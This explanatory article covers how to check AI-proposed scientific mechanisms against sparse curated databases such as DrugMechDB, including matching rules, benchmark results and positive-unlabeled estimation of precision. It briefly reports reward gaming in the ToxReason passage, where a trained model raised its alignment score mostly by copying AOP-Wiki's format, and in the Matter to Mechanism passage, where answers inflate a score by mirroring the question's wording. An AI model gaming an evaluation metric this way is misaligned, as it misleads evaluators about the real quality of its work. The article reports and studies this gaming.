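# Checking scientific mechanisms proposed by AI when few correct answers are known

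## What is a scientific mechanism, and why are so few correct answers known?

A scientific mechanism is a chain of causes that explains how an effect comes about, where changing any step would change the next. A drug's mechanism, for example, runs from the molecule a patient swallows, through the proteins and cell processes it acts on, to the disease it relieves. Researchers want mechanisms because they help answer questions that a success rate alone cannot, such as which patients a drug won't help and what to try instead.

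AI research assistants now write out such chains in large numbers. These systems use language models to read literature or data and to propose, and sometimes test, scientific explanations. Checking the proposals is much harder than producing them. Experts have recorded an accepted mechanism for only a small share of the questions that an assistant can answer, and a laboratory may need weeks or years to test a single proposal. Most proposals therefore can't be compared with an accepted answer.

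### Mechanism, association and prediction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal, widely supported definition of a mechanism as parts whose activities and interactions, organized in the right way, are responsible for the phenomenon. This definition depends mostly on what "responsible for" means. The philosopher James Woodward also required that each part's behavior follow a rule that still holds when somebody interferes with the part, and that it be possible to change each rule separately. Woodward's version is better for checking proposals because it implies what an experimenter would have to do to show that a claimed mechanism is wrong.

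Interfering has a technical meaning here. An *intervention* on a factor is a change, imposed from outside, that can affect the outcome only by way of that factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the word "surgical" for such changes and gives the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings the storm. The reading and the storm therefore show an *association*: knowing one changes the probability of the other. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, a storm is no likelier than before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes *do*(X = x) when somebody has set X to the value x, as opposed to finding it there. In that notation,

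$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{reading low}) > P(\text{storm}), \quad \text{but} \quad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{reading low})) = P(\text{storm}).$$

An association can support excellent predictions. Someone who forecasts storms from a barometer will often be right, even if they wrongly think the needle causes the storms. Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues (2023) point out in *DrugMechDB* that many programs that look for new uses of old drugs work by similarity. If a drug resembles a known treatment for a disease, it becomes a candidate for that disease too. Such a program can also be right that a drug works without containing any statement about how it works.

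Manipulating something is not enough either, unless the manipulation affects the outcome only through that thing. When a doctor hands out pills and the patients recover, the recovery may come from their expectations rather than from the drug's chemistry.

### One drug, from target to disease

Imatinib is a drug against chronic myeloid leukemia (CML), a cancer of the blood-forming cells. Researchers took decades to establish its mechanism, one link at a time. *Chronic myeloid leukemia* (Soverini, Mancini and colleagues, 2018) begins the history in 1960, when Peter Nowell and David Hungerford saw through a light microscope that bone marrow cells from CML patients consistently carried an unusually small chromosome, now called the Philadelphia chromosome. This was only an association at that point, so the chromosome might have caused the leukemia, the leukemia might have damaged the chromosome,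 or something else might have caused both.

In 1973 Janet Rowley found that the small chromosome came from an exchange of material between chromosomes 9 and 22. By the mid-1980s molecular biologists had shown that the exchange joins two genes, BCR and ABL1. The joined gene makes the protein BCR-ABL1, a tyrosine kinase. This type of enzyme changes the behavior of other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. In ordinary ABL1, a small cap at one end restrains this activity. BCR-ABL1 lacks the cap, so the kinase stays on, and cells multiply and survive when they normally would not.

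This explanation was plausible, but showing that the protein causes the disease required interventions. Around 1990, several groups used a virus to put the BCR-ABL1 gene into mouse bone marrow, transplanted the marrow into mice, and got a disease resembling CML. Versions of the gene with a disabled kinase produced no leukemia. This comparison is the important evidence because the disease appeared only when the kinase worked. Imatinib blocks the kinase by occupying the cleft that normally binds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. The drug was approved in 2001, forty-one years after Nowell and Hungerford's observation under the microscope.

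Patients' improvement on imatinib doesn't establish that they improve because it blocks BCR-ABL1, since a drug can act on more than one protein. In *T315I mutation of BCR-ABL1 into human Philadelphia chromosome-positive leukemia cell lines*, Tamai, Inukai and colleagues (2018) intervened on that link by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR/Cas9 to change one amino acid (a building block of proteins) in BCR-ABL1 in three lines of human leukemia cells. In unedited cells, imatinib stopped BCR-ABL1 from activating the next protein, CRKL, and the cells began to die. In edited cells given imatinib, CRKL stayed active and the cells survived.

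The experiment came close to isolating the effect of the edit. In the two cell lines that responded to them, two ordinary chemotherapy drugs worked equally well on edited and unedited cells, so the edit had not made the cells harder to kill in general. The researchers selected the edited cells by growing them in imatinib, which might have favored cells with some other defense. They checked for two known defenses, extra BCR-ABL1 and extra copies of a pump that expels drugs, and found no increase in either.

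One causal claim in the chain, that BCR-ABL1 alone is enough to cause the disease, is still disputed. In their review, Soverini and colleagues describe a mouse engineered to make BCR-ABL1 under the gene's natural controls, which never developed leukemia. They also cite five reports of BCR-ABL1 transcripts in the blood of healthy people, in up to 65% of the adults tested, although the method used is prone to contamination. Other mutations may also be needed before the disease starts. They still conclude that BCR-ABL1 is the main driver of the disease's chronic phase. A mechanism can evidently be understood well enough to build a drug on before anyone knows whether one protein is enough to cause the disease.

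### Why proposals outrun tests

An AI research assistant can propose a step-by-step mechanism for any drug and disease its user enters. It draws on what its language model learned in training, on papers it retrieves and sometimes on data it analyzes. Each additional proposal takes little more than computing time, and the assistant can generate a thousand in parallel.

Such speed helps when answers are also easy to check. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution with negligible effort, often immediately. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and their results are usually only partly informative. The imatinib experiment examined one link of one chain, in cell lines, and growing out the resistant cells alone took 7 to 26 days.

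Proteins with no known function take far longer. Linking one to its function usually takes years, according to *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The paper reviews the output of a machine-learning program that had assigned precise enzyme functions to more than 450 little-understood proteins of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The program's developers had confirmed three of those assignments in the test tube.

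### How curators build a database of mechanisms

Since experiments cannot keep up, evaluators usually score an assistant against answers that experts have already accepted, which people have to collect by hand. DrugMechDB, from the Scripps Research Institute in California, is one such collection for drugs. Its curators started from *indications*, pairs of a drug and a disease it treats, taken from another database, DrugCentral. According to the DrugMechDB project page, they drew half of the pairs at random from the full list and half from a pool of less common diseases, to vary the targets and diseases.

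For each pair, a curator reads reference works, mainly the mechanism-of-action section of DrugBank and the drug descriptions in Inxight Drugs. Review articles, protein and pathway databases and well-sourced Wikipedia articles serve as further reading. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues excluded papers that report experiments so that everything in the database would already have been vetted. This probably makes the records more reliable, but a newly discovered mechanism cannot enter the database until someone has written it up in a secondary source.

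The curator then turns the prose into a directed graph, which is a set of points (the drug, proteins, processes, the disease) joined by labeled arrows. Every path in the graph leads from the drug to the disease and none loops back, as Mohan and Karaletsos (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, explain. DrugMechDB's *Curation Guide* includes a complete record for cortisone acetate and keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea:

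| From | Relationship | To | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortisone acetate | increases activity of | Glucocorticoid receptor | +1 |
| Glucocorticoid receptor | negatively regulates | COX enzymes | −1 |
| COX enzymes | increases abundance of | Prostaglandins | +1 |
| Prostaglandins | located in | Inflammation | none |
| Inflammation | causes | Keratitis | +1 |

The signs of the arrows provide a consistency check. An arrow that raises the next item counts as +1, and one that lowers it counts as −1. The product along the path should be negative, because a treatment reduces the disease. In this example, the product is (+1)(−1)(+1)(+1) = −1. A positive product would mean that the drug makes the disease worse. The guide also recommends roughly three to seven links per path, since two explain too little and eight or more usually give too much detail. If no reasonable source describes a mechanism,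 the curator enters a single arrow, "drug treats disease", so that later curators know someone has already looked for one.

These records are careful summaries, but they do not always meet the standard of intervention. "Located in" is not a causal relationship, and the guide's list of relationships includes "correlated with". In the record for bromocriptine and Parkinson's disease, which Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues use as their example, the link between the dopamine receptors and dopamine is a correlation. The final arrow runs from a nerve tract to the disease, but it is labeled "affected by", which makes the disease the cause.

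DrugMechDB's *Path ID* page for imatinib correctly lists the drug as decreasing the activity of the BCR-ABL protein, but it labels that activity *serine/threonine* kinase activity. Imatinib blocks the protein's tyrosine kinase activity. The BCR part of the protein does contain a serine/threonine kinase region, which may explain the label. An assistant that answered "tyrosine kinase" would be correct, but its answer would not match the database.

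Version 2.0.1 of DrugMechDB, described in 2023, holds 4,583 indications involving 1,580 drugs and 744 diseases. Mohan and Karaletsos used a copy with 4,664 drug-disease pairs. The drugs and diseases in version 2.0.1 could form nearly 1.2 million pairs, and the database covers about 0.4% of them. Most of the remaining pairs are surely not treatments, so they can't all be counted as missing mechanisms, but an assistant has to search through them when its user wants new uses for old drugs.

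An evaluator may be able to use only part of a database. *KGML-xDTD* introduced a program that predicts treatments along with three-link mechanisms for them. An earlier version of DrugMechDB provided 3,327 drug-disease pairs for scoring the program, but only 472 had a path that matched anything it could produce. The developers suspected that this was due to gaps in the program's store of biomedical facts and mismatches between names.

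The shortage of known answers is easier to see with proteins. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues report that 30% to 70% of the proteins in any given genome have no assigned function. Even in *E. coli*, a standard laboratory organism, about a quarter lack a precise one. In UniProtKB, the most widely used database of protein function, estimates of the share of proteins linked to experimental data range from under 0.5% to 15%. Computers inferred most of the functions it lists from similarities between sequences. The gap exists partly because experiments are slow, and partly because some proteins are still labelled "unknown" when a published paper describes what they do but no curator has entered the finding.

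### A thousand proposals and forty answers

A *gold answer* is an answer that experts have curated and accepted as correct, and that an evaluator uses to score a proposal. The *gold set* is all the proposals for which a gold answer exists. *Coverage* is the share of an assistant's proposals that are in the gold set.

*Precision* is the share of proposed mechanisms that are true, and *recall* is the share of true mechanisms that the assistant proposes. An assistant could have perfect precision but almost no recall if it made a single correct proposal, or perfect recall but very low precision if it listed every conceivable mechanism.

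Suppose an assistant proposes one mechanism for each of 1,000 drug-disease pairs. A database covers 40 of the pairs, which form the gold set, and the assistant agrees with the database on 30 of them. Coverage is 40/1,000, or 4%, and agreement within the gold set is 30/40, or 75%.

If the database's entries for all 40 pairs are correct and the comparison is fair, the assistant's precision on the gold set is 75%. Its recall on that set is also 75% if each pair has exactly one true mechanism. However, DrugMechDB has 5,666 paths for 4,583 indications, so some pairs have more than one path. Recall over the whole list can't be calculated because nobody knows how many true mechanisms there are.

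A laboratory choosing what to test cares mostly about the proposals that no database covers, and a score from one set of cases may not carry over to another. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite two recent programs for predicting enzyme functions whose precision and recall ranged from 10% to 80%, depending on the test set. The assistant matched 30 of the 40 gold answers, but its accuracy on the other 960 proposals may be different.

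## When does a proposed mechanism count as matching the known answer?

To report that an assistant agreed with the database on 30 of 40 drug-disease pairs, an evaluator must first decide what counts as agreement. This is easy when the answer is a single name, but a mechanism is a small graph, and two pharmacologists who agree about how a drug works may draw different graphs. The same correct answer can score anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on the matching rule.

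### Why correct answers differ

Some differences are only in the names. One source writes "COX-2" and another "prostaglandin G/H synthase 2" for the same enzyme. Databases reduce this problem by giving each entity a standard identifier, but assistants usually answer in ordinary words, so the evaluator has to match those words to the identifiers.

The level of detail causes more trouble. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues had DrugMechDB's curators combine a series of related concepts into one broader concept and omit whatever added little to the explanation. They acknowledge that the choice of relationships can be subjective. An assistant will list steps missing from the record if it names every enzyme along the way, and will miss recorded steps if it jumps from the receptor to the symptom. The curator may also have recorded only one of several routes by which a drug works.

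An evaluator should accept all of these differences. Errors in direction (whether A acts on B or B acts on A) and in sign (whether A raises or lowers B) are more serious because they change the causal claim. A rule loose enough to allow skipped steps can easily allow a wrong sign too.

### One answer, three scores

Without its labels and signs, DrugMechDB's record for cortisone acetate and keratitis runs as follows:

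cortisone acetate → glucocorticoid receptor → COX enzymes → prostaglandins → inflammation → keratitis

Suppose an assistant answers:

cortisone acetate → cortisol → glucocorticoid receptor → annexin A1 → phospholipase A2 → prostaglandins → keratitis

The body converts cortisone acetate into the active hormone cortisol. Cortisol switches on the receptor, which raises the level of the protein annexin A1. Annexin A1 restrains phospholipase A2, an enzyme that releases the raw material for prostaglandins. Pharmacology textbooks describe this route as well as the one through the COX enzymes, so the answer is correct. Three common rules score it very differently:

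| Rule | What the evaluator counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge matching | Arrows that join the same two items in the record | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Node matching | Items between drug and disease that also appear in the record | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Directional consistency | Arrows that run the same way as a path in the record, after removing unshared items | 3 of 3 (100%) |

No two items are directly linked in both the answer and the record. Between the drug and the disease, the two share only the glucocorticoid receptor and prostaglandins. If the evaluator removes the other intermediate items, the answer becomes cortisone acetate → glucocorticoid receptor → prostaglandins → keratitis, and the record has a path in the same direction for each of these three arrows.

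Suppose the assistant had written that annexin A1 *stimulates* phospholipase A2. The chain would imply that the drug makes keratitis worse, but all three scores would stay the same because none of these rules depends on the signs. DrugMechDB's check on the product of the signs would catch the mistake.

A completely wrong mechanism can also score 100% on directional consistency. If an answer shares only the drug and the disease with the record, the comparison reduces it to a single arrow from drug to disease, and every record contains a path in that direction. The score is therefore informative only alongside the share of matching nodes.

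Scores for real answers also vary with the matching rule. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi, 2026) applies several rules to the output of one program. The program merges DrugMechDB's records into a single large graph and searches it for explanations, using a language model to judge which steps look promising. On 15 drug-disease pairs, its precision and recall were 71% and 83% for nodes, 44% and 64% for edges, and 27% and 33% for complete paths.

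The program could only use items already in DrugMechDB, so it shared the curators' vocabulary, but it still described mechanisms differently. For benazepril, a blood-pressure drug, both the program's path and the record show the drug's active form inhibiting an enzyme called ACE, which lowers the hormone angiotensin II. The record then continues through the kidney's retention of sodium and water, while the program's path goes through aldosterone, the hormone that makes the kidney retain sodium, and adds "hypertension" before "hypertensive disorder". The complete-path score for this pair was zero.

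Some evaluators give partial credit. In *oMeBench* (2025), a test on the mechanisms of organic reactions, the scoring program lines up the proposed and correct steps in order and gives some credit for an intermediate molecule that resembles the right one. For one score in *BIOME-Bench* (2025), a test on biological pathways, a language model picks out the links in the gold graph that an explanation supports. It may not pick links outside that graph, so an assistant can invent steps without lowering this score, and a separate grade is needed to detect them.

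### GPT-4o on a thousand known treatments

Mohan and Karaletsos used node matching and directional consistency together in November 2025. They drew 1,000 drug-disease pairs at random from DrugMechDB and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the mechanism of each. They added 1,000 pairs for which the model should have found no mechanism. In half of these, the drug is harmful in that disease, and in the other half, a large biomedical database lists no direct relationship between the two. A program matched entity names using approximate text matching, then compared the order of the matched entities.

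When the prompt named the disease, GPT-4o's accuracy was 92%. An answer counted as accurate if the model returned any mechanism for a real treatment, or none for a false one, so this figure doesn't measure how many mechanisms were correct. GPT-4o returned a mechanism for 85% of the real treatments and declined to give one for 98% of the false ones. In the mechanisms it returned, only 37% of the interior nodes (those between the drug and the disease) matched the record, while 90% of the reduced edges were directionally consistent.

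Mohan and Karaletsos interpret the low node score as a sign that GPT-4o was expressing the same mechanisms differently. One of their comparisons supports this. When the prompt replaced the disease's name with the one or two entities next to it in the record, the node score rose to 50%, even with those entities excluded from scoring. The hint probably indicated which version of the mechanism they wanted.

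The 90% edge score is weaker support. In a later experiment with five models, 16% to 29% of the mechanisms returned for one type of question shared no interior node with the reference. Edge agreement still averaged at least 97%, so the measure evidently did not penalize these answers. Some of them may have been good alternatives and others wrong, and neither score can separate the two.

### Changing one link in the chain

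A model could also match a record by having memorized it. Mohan and Karaletsos therefore wrote 6,000 questions, each about what would follow if one link in a known mechanism were changed. The prompt presented the change as something doctors had observed in patients taking an experimental drug.

Some questions *added* a link between two mechanisms. For example, acamprosate acts on the protein GABBR1, so a new link from GABBR1 into the chain for high blood pressure would make the drug a possible treatment for that condition. Other questions *deleted* a link, so that the drug should stop working, or *inverted* one, so that the drug should fail or do harm. Control questions added a link with the wrong sign or made a change involving an irrelevant protein.

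When the altered link started at the drug named in the question, the five models answered 76–89% of the questions correctly without the mechanism in the prompt and 96–99% with it. On the other questions, where the altered link lay deeper in the chain, they answered 45–66% correctly without the mechanism and 75–95% with it.

The models did worst when the deleted link was deep in the chain. They correctly concluded that the drug would stop working in only 15% to 28% of these cases, compared with 84% to 96% when they were given the mechanism. A question about a deep link does not state how that link connects to the drug, so the model has to recall the steps in between before it can reason about them. The large improvement from supplying the mechanism suggests that recall was a big part of the difficulty. A regression on 2,000 answers about deep links found no significant effect of the link's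 distance from the drug or the disease, or of the chain's total length.

Some of the failures are due to incomplete gold answers. On deleted and inverted deep links, the models' most common response was that the change blocked only one of the drug's mechanisms. Mohan and Karaletsos scored this as wrong, but in one case they searched the web and confirmed that the drug had another mechanism, which was missing from DrugMechDB. Accepting this response in every case would raise the score on deep deletions from 15–28% to 64–85%.

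That would be too generous, because the response was sometimes plainly mistaken. One question supposed that the antibiotic ceftriaxone *increases* the activity of a bacterial protein it normally inhibits, and OpenAI's o4-mini suggested that a higher dose might be needed. The true score lies between the strict and the generous one.

Newer models have replaced all five that Mohan and Karaletsos tested (GPT-4o, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3-4B), so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The problems with the matching rule and incomplete records would affect newer models equally.

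### From chains to networks

A drug's recorded mechanism usually has a handful of links. Tewari, Dahl and colleagues tested whether large language models could reconstruct networks with more than a hundred links (*Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, eLife, 2026). The known answers were three networks that researchers had assembled by hand from the literature. They describe how heart muscle cells enlarge, how fibroblasts (cells that produce connective tissue) become active, and how heart cells respond to stretching.

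The researchers gave Gemini 3.0 Pro-Preview, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 the list of genes in each network and asked which genes directly stimulate or inhibit which others. Each model answered ten times per network.

The models recovered 38% to 64% of the links in the heart-enlargement network, 24% to 60% in the fibroblast network and 29% to 65% in the stretch network. They did best on the first contact between a signal and its receptor and on pathways that many cell types share, and worse on gene regulation specific to one cell type. The preprint, *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models*, had reported 24% to 58% with older models, so the newer models raised the top of the range only a little.

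Gemini generally had much higher precision than GPT or Claude. The three had similar F1 scores (an average of precision and recall that drops sharply if either is low), which implies that Gemini found fewer of the true links. Ordinary accuracy would have been useless here, because a program that proposed no links would score 98%. The heart-enlargement network has 106 nodes and 191 links out of 106² = 11,236 possible ones, so that program would be right about the other 11,045.

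The answers also varied from run to run. Together, the thirty answers for the heart-enlargement network contain 158 of the 191 links, or 83%, well above the 64% at the top of the reported range, so the models and runs evidently found partly different links. But pooling the answers also collects every wrong link that any run proposed, and it still misses 33 true links.

It is less clear how often the models got the signs right. When a reviewer asked about this, Tewari and colleagues replied that about 14% of the links in the curated heart-enlargement network are inhibitory, compared with 8% to 11% of the models' links. Similar proportions don't show that the models marked the right links as inhibitory.

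### Why good recovery did not predict growth

A network is useful if it predicts what happens when an experimenter changes something. The curated networks had correctly predicted 77% to 95% of the results in experiments not used to build them. Tewari and colleagues ran the same simulations on the models' networks, keeping only the links that matched the curated ones, and these networks correctly predicted 6% to 33% of the results.

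Part of the reason is that a signal can't cross a gap in a chain. If a model has a 60% chance of recovering each link, independently of the others, its chance of recovering every link in a five-link chain is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Real omissions are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative. Restoring the unmatched links helped substantially only in the fibroblast network.

The contrast was sharper in metabolism. Tewari and colleagues asked the same models to reconstruct the core metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli* from its genes. A reaction counted as recovered only if the model gave exactly the right substances in the right proportions. Even under this rule, the models recovered 64% to 91% of the 66 reactions that have known genes.

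The researchers then simulated whether each reconstructed bacterium could grow on each of 14 carbon sources, such as glucose or acetate. The simulation looks for reaction rates at which the cell makes and uses up every internal substance equally fast, while producing what it needs to grow. For most of the networks, the simulation either found no such rates or predicted no growth on any carbon source. A few networks from Gemini and Claude were nearly as accurate as the curated network.

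Tewari and colleagues suspect that the other networks lacked key reactions. GPT, for instance, left out two steps of glycolysis, the main pathway for breaking down sugar. The matching rule may also have hidden some errors. It ignored whether a reaction can run backward, but the simulation used the directions the models had given. A reaction could count as recovered and still block growth because the model had labeled it as running only one way.

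One of the journal's reviewers objected that the models had received exactly the right list of genes. A researcher studying a new process doesn't know in advance which genes matter, so the reviewer proposed mixing in irrelevant genes to see whether the models would leave them out. Tewari and colleagues replied that knowledge of biological networks is always incomplete, so nobody can be certain that a gene is irrelevant.

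This is a fair point, but it applies equally to the links. When the researchers calculated precision, they counted every link absent from the curated network as false, while warning that some might be real. They could have treated added genes the same way. As it is, the recall figures apply to an assistant that has been told which parts to connect, which makes the task considerably easier. Newer models have also replaced these three.

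### What does the gold answer rest on?

A match gives a proposal no more support than the gold answer has. The curated signaling networks have a good record of predicting experiments, although individual links in them could still be wrong. Other benchmarks use gold answers that have much less support.

*ToxReason* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can explain how a chemical damages the liver, heart or kidneys. Its gold answers come from AOP-Wiki, a public collection of adverse outcome pathways, which are causal chains from a chemical's first effect on a protein to the harm it does to an organ. The researchers assigned a pathway to a chemical if one database showed the chemical acting on the first protein and another linked it to the final disease, which gave them 193 test chemicals.

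The evidence for each chemical therefore covers the two ends of the chain. The middle steps come from the general pathway, and nobody needs to have observed them with that chemical. A model that matches the pathway has given an accepted explanation of how such damage can happen, but this chemical may cause it in a different way.

In one of the examples, the gold answer is AOP-Wiki's *Glucocorticoid Receptor activation leading to hepatic steatosis* (2020), in which activating the receptor reduces the liver's burning of fat, so fat accumulates. But the chemical structure in the example is that of mifepristone, which doctors use to *block* this receptor, although it can weakly activate it under some conditions. Blocking the receptor can also promote a fatty liver, so the gold answer's outcome may be right even if the direction of its first step is wrong. An assistant that correctly described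 mifepristone as a blocker would still disagree with the gold answer.

More than one route also leads to the same outcome. AOP-Wiki has another pathway, still under development in February 2026, in which activation of the same receptor leads to a fatty liver through insulin resistance and an influx of fatty acids. An answer that followed this route would match this entry but not the other.

Park and colleagues used a language model to score each explanation against the gold pathway. They also used an alignment score, which gives credit for similar steps in the same order and deducts for missing or extra ones. The models that gave the best explanations did not always make the best predictions. GPT-5.1 had the highest explanation score of the models without special training, but the lowest score for predicting toxicity among the five closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private).

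Park and colleagues then trained a small model with the alignment score as part of its reward. The model's alignment score rose from 0.48 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the judge's grade for biological fidelity rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 out of 10. GPT-5.1 scored 0.51 for alignment and 6.4 for fidelity. The trained model apparently learned to lay out its answers like AOP-Wiki entries faster than it learned biology.

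*Matter to Mechanism* (Sourav, He and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract a problem and its proposed solution from each of 2,645 materials science papers, many of them about batteries. The main scores measure whether an assistant's answer has the features of a good hypothesis, such as a specific mechanism that addresses the stated problem. They do not compare the answer with the paper's solution, because a problem can have several good solutions.

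Simple formulas stand in for these features. The score for a specific mechanism depends on technical terms, measurements with units, names of laboratory techniques and the length of the explanation. The score for addressing the problem depends partly on phrases such as "leading to", and answers can raise it by repeating words from the question. The published solutions scored lower than every AI system on addressing the problem, although they had the highest overall score. Sourav and colleagues say that a model can outscore the published solutions in this way when its answer mirrors the wording of the problem. They also found that deliberate mirroring raised this score but lowered the overall score.

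Their worked example concerns a battery cathode that conducts poorly and loses capacity. The paper's solution, which combines fluorine, smaller particles and a carbon coating, scores 0.608 overall. An alternative that adds molybdenum and niobium scores 0.612. Sourav and colleagues present this as evidence that the benchmark gives high scores for scientific quality rather than for agreement with one paper. But the paper reported better capacity and stability for its cathode, and the alternative's slightly higher score is no evidence that it would work in a battery.

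## What does it mean when a proposed mechanism is missing from the database?

In the example of 1,000 proposals, the database covers 40 drug-disease pairs, so an evaluator has to decide what to do with the other 960.

*Closed-world scoring* counts a proposal missing from the database as false, while *open-world scoring* counts it as unknown. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, compare the problem to reading medical records, which list diagnosed diseases but usually not the diseases a patient doesn't have. Diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so anyone who assumed the records were complete would count many diabetics as healthy.

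Of the assistant's 1,000 proposals, 30 agree with the database, 10 disagree and 960 are not covered by it. Closed-world scoring counts the uncovered proposals as false, which gives a precision of 3%. Open-world scoring counts them as unknown, so precision could be anywhere from 3%, if they are all false, to 99%, if they are all true. Even the upper limit assumes that the 10 disagreements are errors, but a correct answer can disagree with the record if the drug has two mechanisms. A laboratory can't plan around a range this wide, so evaluators usually add an assumption to narrow it.

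### Dividing by coverage

The usual assumption is that the covered pairs resemble the rest. Let *C* mean that the database covers a pair, and *T* that the assistant's proposal for it is true. Closed-world scoring gives credit only when both hold:

$$P(T \text{ and } C) = P(C) \times P(T \mid C), \quad \text{or} \quad 0.03 = 0.04 \times 0.75.$$

Dividing the closed-world score by the coverage gives 0.03/0.04 = 75%. This is the same as 30/40, so the division simply removes the 960 uncovered proposals from the calculation. Precision over the whole list also depends on them:

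$$P(T) = 0.04 \times 0.75 + 0.96 \times P(T \mid \text{not } C).$$

The precision of the full list is 75% only if 75% of the uncovered proposals are also true. This will hold, within sampling error, if the 40 covered pairs are a random sample of the 1,000. But if only 20% of the 960 uncovered proposals are true, the list contains 30 + 192 = 222 true mechanisms, a precision of 22%, and the evaluator still sees 30 matches out of 40.

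### The labeling probability

Machine learning researchers study this problem as *learning from positive and unlabeled data*. They know some cases are true (the "positive" ones), and the rest could each be true or false. For a proposal with features *x*, let *y* = 1 if it is true and *s* = 1 if the database confirms it. The theory assumes the database never confirms a false proposal.

The *labeling probability*, e(x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x), is the chance that the database confirms a true proposal with features *x*. Its average over all the true proposals is the *label frequency*, c = P(s = 1 | y = 1). If the labeling probability is the same for every true proposal, the confirmed ones are *selected completely at random*. This is the setting of Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, from 2008. It leads to a simple correction:

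$$P(s=1 \mid x) = c \times P(y=1 \mid x), \quad \text{so} \quad P(y=1) = \frac{P(s=1)}{c}.$$

Dividing the closed-world score by *c*, the share of true proposals that the database confirms, therefore gives the correct precision. The 4% coverage is a share of all proposals, true or false, and it equals *c* if the covered pairs are a random sample. In the case with 222 true mechanisms, *c* is 30/222, or 13.5%, so the precision is 3% divided by 13.5%, or 22%.

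Closed-world scores can still help compare assistants. If a rival scores 6% on a list of the same length, it is twice as precise, provided the database confirms the same share of each assistant's true proposals. The comparison fails if the rival mostly proposes mechanisms for famous drugs, because curators are more likely to have recorded those mechanisms.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, argue that most data of this kind is biased, for example because the labeled cases were easier to obtain or more obviously true. If the evaluator knows the probability e(x) that each true mechanism is in the database, they can correct for this by counting each confirmed proposal as 1/e(x) proposals. A confirmed mechanism that had a 10% chance of being in the database then counts as ten true ones, and one that had a 1% chance counts as a hundred.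 But nobody knows these probabilities for drug mechanisms.

### Why the database cannot reveal its own gaps

The 30 confirmed proposals are compatible with very different lists:

| Share of true proposals that the database confirms (*c*) | True proposals among the 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 750 | 75% |
| 6% | 500 | 50% |
| 10% | 300 | 30% |
| 30% | 100 | 10% |

Bekker and Davis explain that labels can be missing either because few cases are true or because few true cases have been labeled, and the data can't be used to tell which. A larger list doesn't help, because the same four rows would fit a million proposals with 30,000 confirmations.

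Recall is easier to estimate than precision. Suppose a program examines 10,000 possible links between proteins and accepts 1,000 of them. A database confirms 50 of the 10,000, and the program accepted 40 of those. If the 50 are a random sample of the true links, the program's recall is about 80%. But its precision depends on how many of the 10,000 links are true. If 250 are true, the program found about 200 of them and its precision is about 20%, whereas if 1,000 are true, it found about 800 and its precision is about 80%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct the measured precision when the proportion of unlabeled cases that are true is known.

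That proportion, or the label frequency, has to come from another source. One option is to assume that true and false cases never look alike, which would let a program pick out the unlabeled true ones. This is hard to believe for mechanisms, because replacing "inhibits" with "stimulates" can make a correct chain false with no other change.

Another option is to take a group of proposals known to be true and count how many the database contains. If independent experiments had established 50 of the assistant's proposals and the database contained 5 of them, *c* would be about 10% and precision about 30%. However, well-studied mechanisms are more likely both to have been tested and to have been recorded in the database, so the estimate of *c* would be too high and the estimate of precision too low.

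Testing a random sample of the 960 proposals missing from the database is the most direct solution. It is also the most expensive, but it requires no assumption about how curators chose their entries.

### Few databases record refutations

If a database contains only true statements, open-world scoring can never mark a proposal as false. Every proposal is either confirmed or unknown, so precision among the judged proposals is always 100%. The 10 errors in the drug example come from counting any disagreement with the recorded mechanism as a refutation.

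Recorded refutations would be better evidence, but few exist. *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction* (Youngs, Penfold-Brown and colleagues, 2014) notes that databases such as the Gene Ontology, a standard catalog of what genes and proteins do, rarely record that a gene lacks a particular function. DrugMechDB has a similar gap, since its single-arrow "drug treats disease" entries don't mean that anyone has ruled out a mechanism.

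This is probably partly because curators work from published sources, and researchers publish failed tests less often than successful ones. A negative result is also harder to summarize. An enzyme that does nothing in a test tube may need a partner protein that was missing, so "does not perform this reaction" is true only under stated conditions. And since each protein has a few functions and lacks thousands, curators would have to decide which absences are worth recording.

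Failing to record refutations can badly distort a score. Suppose 200 of an assistant's 1,000 proposals are true, and a database holds test results for 10% of the true ones but only 1% of the false ones. It then contains 20 confirmations and 8 refutations, so the assistant's precision appears to be 20/28, or 71%. If the database held 10% of both, it would contain 20 confirmations and 80 refutations, and the estimate would be the correct 20%.

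A store of negative results would therefore improve the estimate most if it recorded failures about as often as successes. It would also spare laboratories from repeating failed tests. To be useful, each entry would have to state which link the researchers tested, how they intervened, under what conditions, and the smallest effect they could have detected.

Without such a store, developers choose their negative examples by rules of thumb. Youngs and colleagues compared these rules using a temporal holdout, in which they chose the examples from older data and checked them against later annotations.

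### CAFA and the growth of databases

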